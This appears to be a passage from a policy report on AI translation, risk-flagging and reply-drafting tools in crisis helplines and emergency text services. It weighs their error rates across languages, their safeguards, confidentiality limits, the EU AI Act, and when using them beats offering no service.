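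Court and colleagues establish who could notice a mistake by the translation system. The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation but usually cannot read the original. The person texting sees neither the translation nor the language the program detected, and nobody tells them that a machine is translating. Many people with limited English could spot a bad English translation of their own words, so showing it to them would be an easy check. It might also slow down or confuse someone in an emergency, which Court and colleagues say needs testing. They give no error rates, and one visit with two testers would be too little to estimate them. They also record no case in which the system harmed a real texter.

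Another safeguard is a voice call, which can have a human interpreter. Dispatchers ask everyone who texts whether they can safely call, but this works only if the person can read the question.

The centre's staff could not have learned about these limits from the product. Their supplier had given them no evaluation data, no human translator checks a sample of messages, and nobody measures whether the tool achieves its stated aim of faster responses. The public knew even less, as no press coverage included the list of 55 languages. The list leaves out some of the county's most common languages, and messages in non-Latin scripts get through on only one phone network.

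Deaf children who sign to an AI product may face a similar problem. *Not What a Child Expressed* (2026) points out that a safety check on such a product receives only a machine translation of the signing. According to the paper, these translations have documented weaknesses in negation, reference, emotion and context, all of which can determine whether a message is a cry for help. The risk to these children is an inference from known translation errors, and the paper proposes an audit to run before such products go into use.

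### What happens after a miss

When a model on a staffed helpline fails to flag a caller in danger, the caller is still talking to a counsellor, who may well recognise the danger without the alert. Counsellors would be more likely to miss it too if they came to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. They might do so more readily in a language for which they had never seen the model's error rate, but this is conjecture.

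Errors earlier in the chain can cost more. Suppose 100 high-risk people phone a line that answers 90% of calls, the recent rate for 988 as a whole. If translation then fails for 6.3% of the calls, as it did for otherwise usable Lebanese ones, and the model finds 89% of the rest, the number flagged is

100 × 0.90 × 0.937 × 0.89 ≈ 75.

These rates come from different services, so the result is only illustrative. But if the line answered 80% of calls in another language, it would flag about 67, the same loss as if the model's recall fell by ten points. The ten additional unanswered callers would also not reach a counsellor. A helpline that wants to serve Arabic speakers better should therefore look at its staffing before its choice of encoder.

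A missed emergency is most dangerous where the model decides whether a person reads the message. The Kenyan service PROMPTS answers most questions automatically, so if its software classified an emergency as a routine question, staff might never see it. The projection of nearly two million extra triage errors in India concerns this kind of use, but it is a loose inference from test scores.

### False alarms and the police

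When a chat at Sahar is about imminent danger, the volunteer and supervisor can agree to send police to the person's door during the chat. According to Levi-Belz and colleagues, people in such chats typically write "I just took 10 pills" or say they are on the way to a bridge.

No model triggered these observed escalations, and the study does not show how many of the visits were necessary. In testing, about 53% of the model's alarms were for people at general risk for whom the volunteer and supervisor had not called anyone. If every alarm went straight to the police, more than half of the visits would go to people the helpline had judged not to need one.

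Under Sahar's procedure, two people must be convinced that a caller is in danger before officers go to the caller's home. This is a strong safeguard against false alarms as long as both can read the conversation. It would be weaker if a supervisor had to rely on a translation that turned a Lebanese parent's endearment into a wish to die. Nobody has reported such a case. An unnecessary visit may also be worse for some groups, such as people who fear the police or cannot explain themselves to the officers, and it may stop them from contacting a helpline again. These effects have not been measured either.

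If a model raises more false alarms in one language, the supervisors who cover that language have less time for everyone else in that language's queue. A bilingual service would therefore need to estimate separately how many extra reviews false alarms create in each language.

### When clients suspect a machine

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) studied counsellors on a live helpline who used an AI copilot to draft replies, though it did not examine language gaps. In a survey, 21.4% of the counsellors found the copilot robotic, and 16.1% mentioned clients asking whether they were talking to an AI. One counsellor said of the suggested replies, "They're still not my sentences". Some counsellors told interviewers they used the copilot less after a client had asked about AI.

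Even when the counsellor had no AI assistance, clients suspected AI in 1.5% of conversations. That share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. At Sahar's 175 chats a day, 2.6% would be four or five people. A helpline that attributed every such suspicion to its copilot would overestimate the tool's effect.

Some counsellors thought that instant answers, perfect grammar and formal phrasing caused the suspicion. If they are right, the problem could be worse in Arabic, where a model may reply to dialect in formal Arabic, and in Ukrainian, where one rater found some models' replies much less natural than their English ones. Counsellors can rewrite stiff drafts, but they save no time if they have to rewrite every one. Arabic-speaking volunteers might then get less help from the tool than their Hebrew-speaking colleagues, and their callers would keep waiting, though nobody seems to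 have measured this.

### Missing from the records

The Sahar records that Astrin and colleagues used contain about 13 Hebrew chats for every Arabic one. Among chats with general risk, which matter most for detecting risk, the ratio is 23 to 1. Sahar's published risk models are for Hebrew.

A line that is open for a quarter of the day collects fewer chats, which makes it harder to train and test a model. People who found the line closed are missing from both the training and test data, so a model cannot learn from them and no test counts them as missed. The same applies to people who switched to Hebrew, and to anyone who included Arabic or Russian words in a Hebrew chat, since the early risk study deleted those words before training.

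Arabic speakers may also have had less privacy protection. Astrin and colleagues removed names from the Hebrew chats with a tool that a large Israeli health organisation had built for clinical and conversational Hebrew. For the Arabic chats, they used a general name-finding model based on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language. They then searched both sets for remaining identifiers, such as local phone numbers. The Arabic model could well overlook names in dialect, but there is no published count of the names it missed.

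Collecting more Arabic chats for research is only a partial remedy, because people in crisis would be supplying data for a tool they may never get to use. Longer helpline hours would help callers immediately and also produce more chats for research.

### Confidential chats and untested models

Helplines promise confidentiality, and many people would not write without it. The promise also limits what anyone can find out about performance gaps. The Lebanese lifeline processed speech on site. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of counsellors at the American service Crisis Text Line, kept the conversations on internal servers, trained all its language models locally and sent nothing to an outside LLM. Levi-Belz and colleagues have not made their data public because of agreements with the helpline, though other researchers can ask for access.

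As a result, few people can repeat the work. A reader can sometimes correct a misprinted score using the other reported scores, but cannot rerun the model or read the chats it missed. Outside researchers also cannot easily compare a Hebrew model with a multilingual one on the same helpline test, the comparison this field most lacks.

Confidentiality also prevented the CARE study from testing the strongest commercial models. Such models now do almost as well on exam questions in Arabic and Hindi as in English, so published helpline results may show a larger gap between languages than the best models would. But a helpline that cannot send its chats to an outside company cannot use those models either, so its callers are affected by the gap in the models it can run itself.

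The Ohio emergency centre uses a commercial service on live messages and has no evaluation data, whereas CARE has thousands of test results but no volunteer has used it in a chat. Research ethics boards and helplines' own rules govern what researchers may do with old conversations. A public body buying software may face much lighter checks, even though any mistakes affect people immediately.

### What the law requires

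Court and colleagues list federal and state laws that require emergency services in the United States to be accessible to people with limited English. This duty applies whether or not a service uses AI, so a 911 centre must still serve someone who writes Nepali in Latin letters, even if its translation program cannot read the message. Rules on AI itself are less complete. Ohio has detailed requirements for how state bodies plan, buy and govern AI, but the city that runs the emergency centre had no equivalent for its own departments.

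The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency, oversight and evaluation. Its high-risk category includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending emergency services, or triage patients who need emergency care. The duties for such systems do not apply yet. When they do, their reach over helpline tools will depend on what each tool does:

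- A model that sorts maternal health messages into emergencies and routine questions comes closest to patient triage.
- A suicide risk flag is less clear. A charity's chat line is not an emergency number, but a flag that helped decide where to send the police would be hard to tell apart from a dispatch tool.
- A program that drafts replies for a volunteer probably falls outside the category.
- So, perhaps, does one that only translates. It assigns no priority, even though a mistranslation could determine the priority that a dispatcher assigns.

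This is one reading of the category's wording, and regulators or courts may interpret it differently. Most of the services discussed so far are in Israel, Lebanon, India, Africa or the United States. The German service krisenchat is the main exception, and the Act would matter most directly to services like it.

### When the alternative is no service

An imperfect tool is easiest to justify when nobody would otherwise answer. Uganda's child helpline, Sauti 116, has a free support chatbot, Buddy, which UNICEF presents as a way to reach young people who cannot afford other services. The helpline handles about 1,500 calls a day, according to UNICEF's *SAUTI 116 Child Helpline facility in Kampala hailed for protecting the vulnerable*, and a chatbot can reply when every counsellor is busy.

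Contact with a helpline may well save lives. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) cites a study of Americans aged 15 to 34 that found 4,400 fewer suicides than projected after the launch of 988, a difference of 11%. In the states that used the line most, the difference was 18%. The data do not show that 988 was the cause, but they make it plausible that leaving people without a helpline harms them. Withholding services until they work equally well in every language could then do more harm than the gap itself.

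A rough calculation shows how much error this argument can tolerate. In *Script Gap*, four of the best models recognised 65.4% of the emergencies in romanised messages and labelled 15.3% as non-emergencies. Let b be the benefit to someone whose emergency the model recognises, and h the harm to someone it wrongly reassures. If the people it asks for more detail neither gain nor lose, and false alarms cost nothing, the tool does more good than no service when

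0.654b > 0.153h, or h < 4.3b.

These people would be better off without the tool only if wrong reassurance did more than four times as much harm as recognition does good. That is possible, since a woman who would have gone to hospital may stay at home after getting a message that her bleeding is normal. Without the tool, she would have relied on her own judgement, which might have been right.

The strongest objection is that "no service" is often the wrong comparison. Court and colleagues note that news coverage tends to compare machine translation with no language access at all, although the law's baseline is a qualified interpreter. Their own city already had interpreters for voice calls, yet a local news report favourably described the texting tool as something callers could use "instead of relying on language interpreters". If a nurse would have recognised 90 of 100 emergencies and a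 model recognises 65, replacing the nurse with the model means 25 more are missed, not counting the harm of wrong reassurance. A weak tool can also make a better service less likely, because a city that advertises 55 languages may see less need to pay for interpreters. This effect on funding is conjecture, but the news report shows that an extra option can be presented as a replacement.

Another objection is fairness. English speakers would get a tool that had been tested and had human support, while speakers of other languages would get neither safeguard. They would also be the least able to complain, since they may not know a machine was involved. Court and colleagues recommend minimum conditions adapted from guidance on AI interpreting. Users should be able to accept or decline the tool, switch promptly to a human interpreter, and report errors easily, and the provider should publish quality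 results over time.

On balance, deployment is justified when the tool adds to what people already have, someone has tested it in the language concerned, and a person can take over. The first tests can be simple. CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language technology, describes how UNICEF teams in West and Central Africa collected published scores for language models and had people evaluate models by hand where there were no scores. The teams wanted to find out which of the models available for a language work acceptably, including with dialect and on topics sensitive for children. Testing of Uganda's chatbot would naturally start with English and Luganda, the languages callers to Sauti 116 speak most, according to UNICEF's *Sauti 116 bolsters government response to violence and abuse in homes*.

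The case for using a language model fails when the model replaces people who were doing the job better. If Sahar used a tested Arabic model, with a supervisor on call, to cover some of the 18 hours a day when its Arabic line is closed, Arabic speakers would probably benefit. They would probably be worse off if Sahar then used the model to replace the Arabic-speaking volunteers who cover the other six hours.
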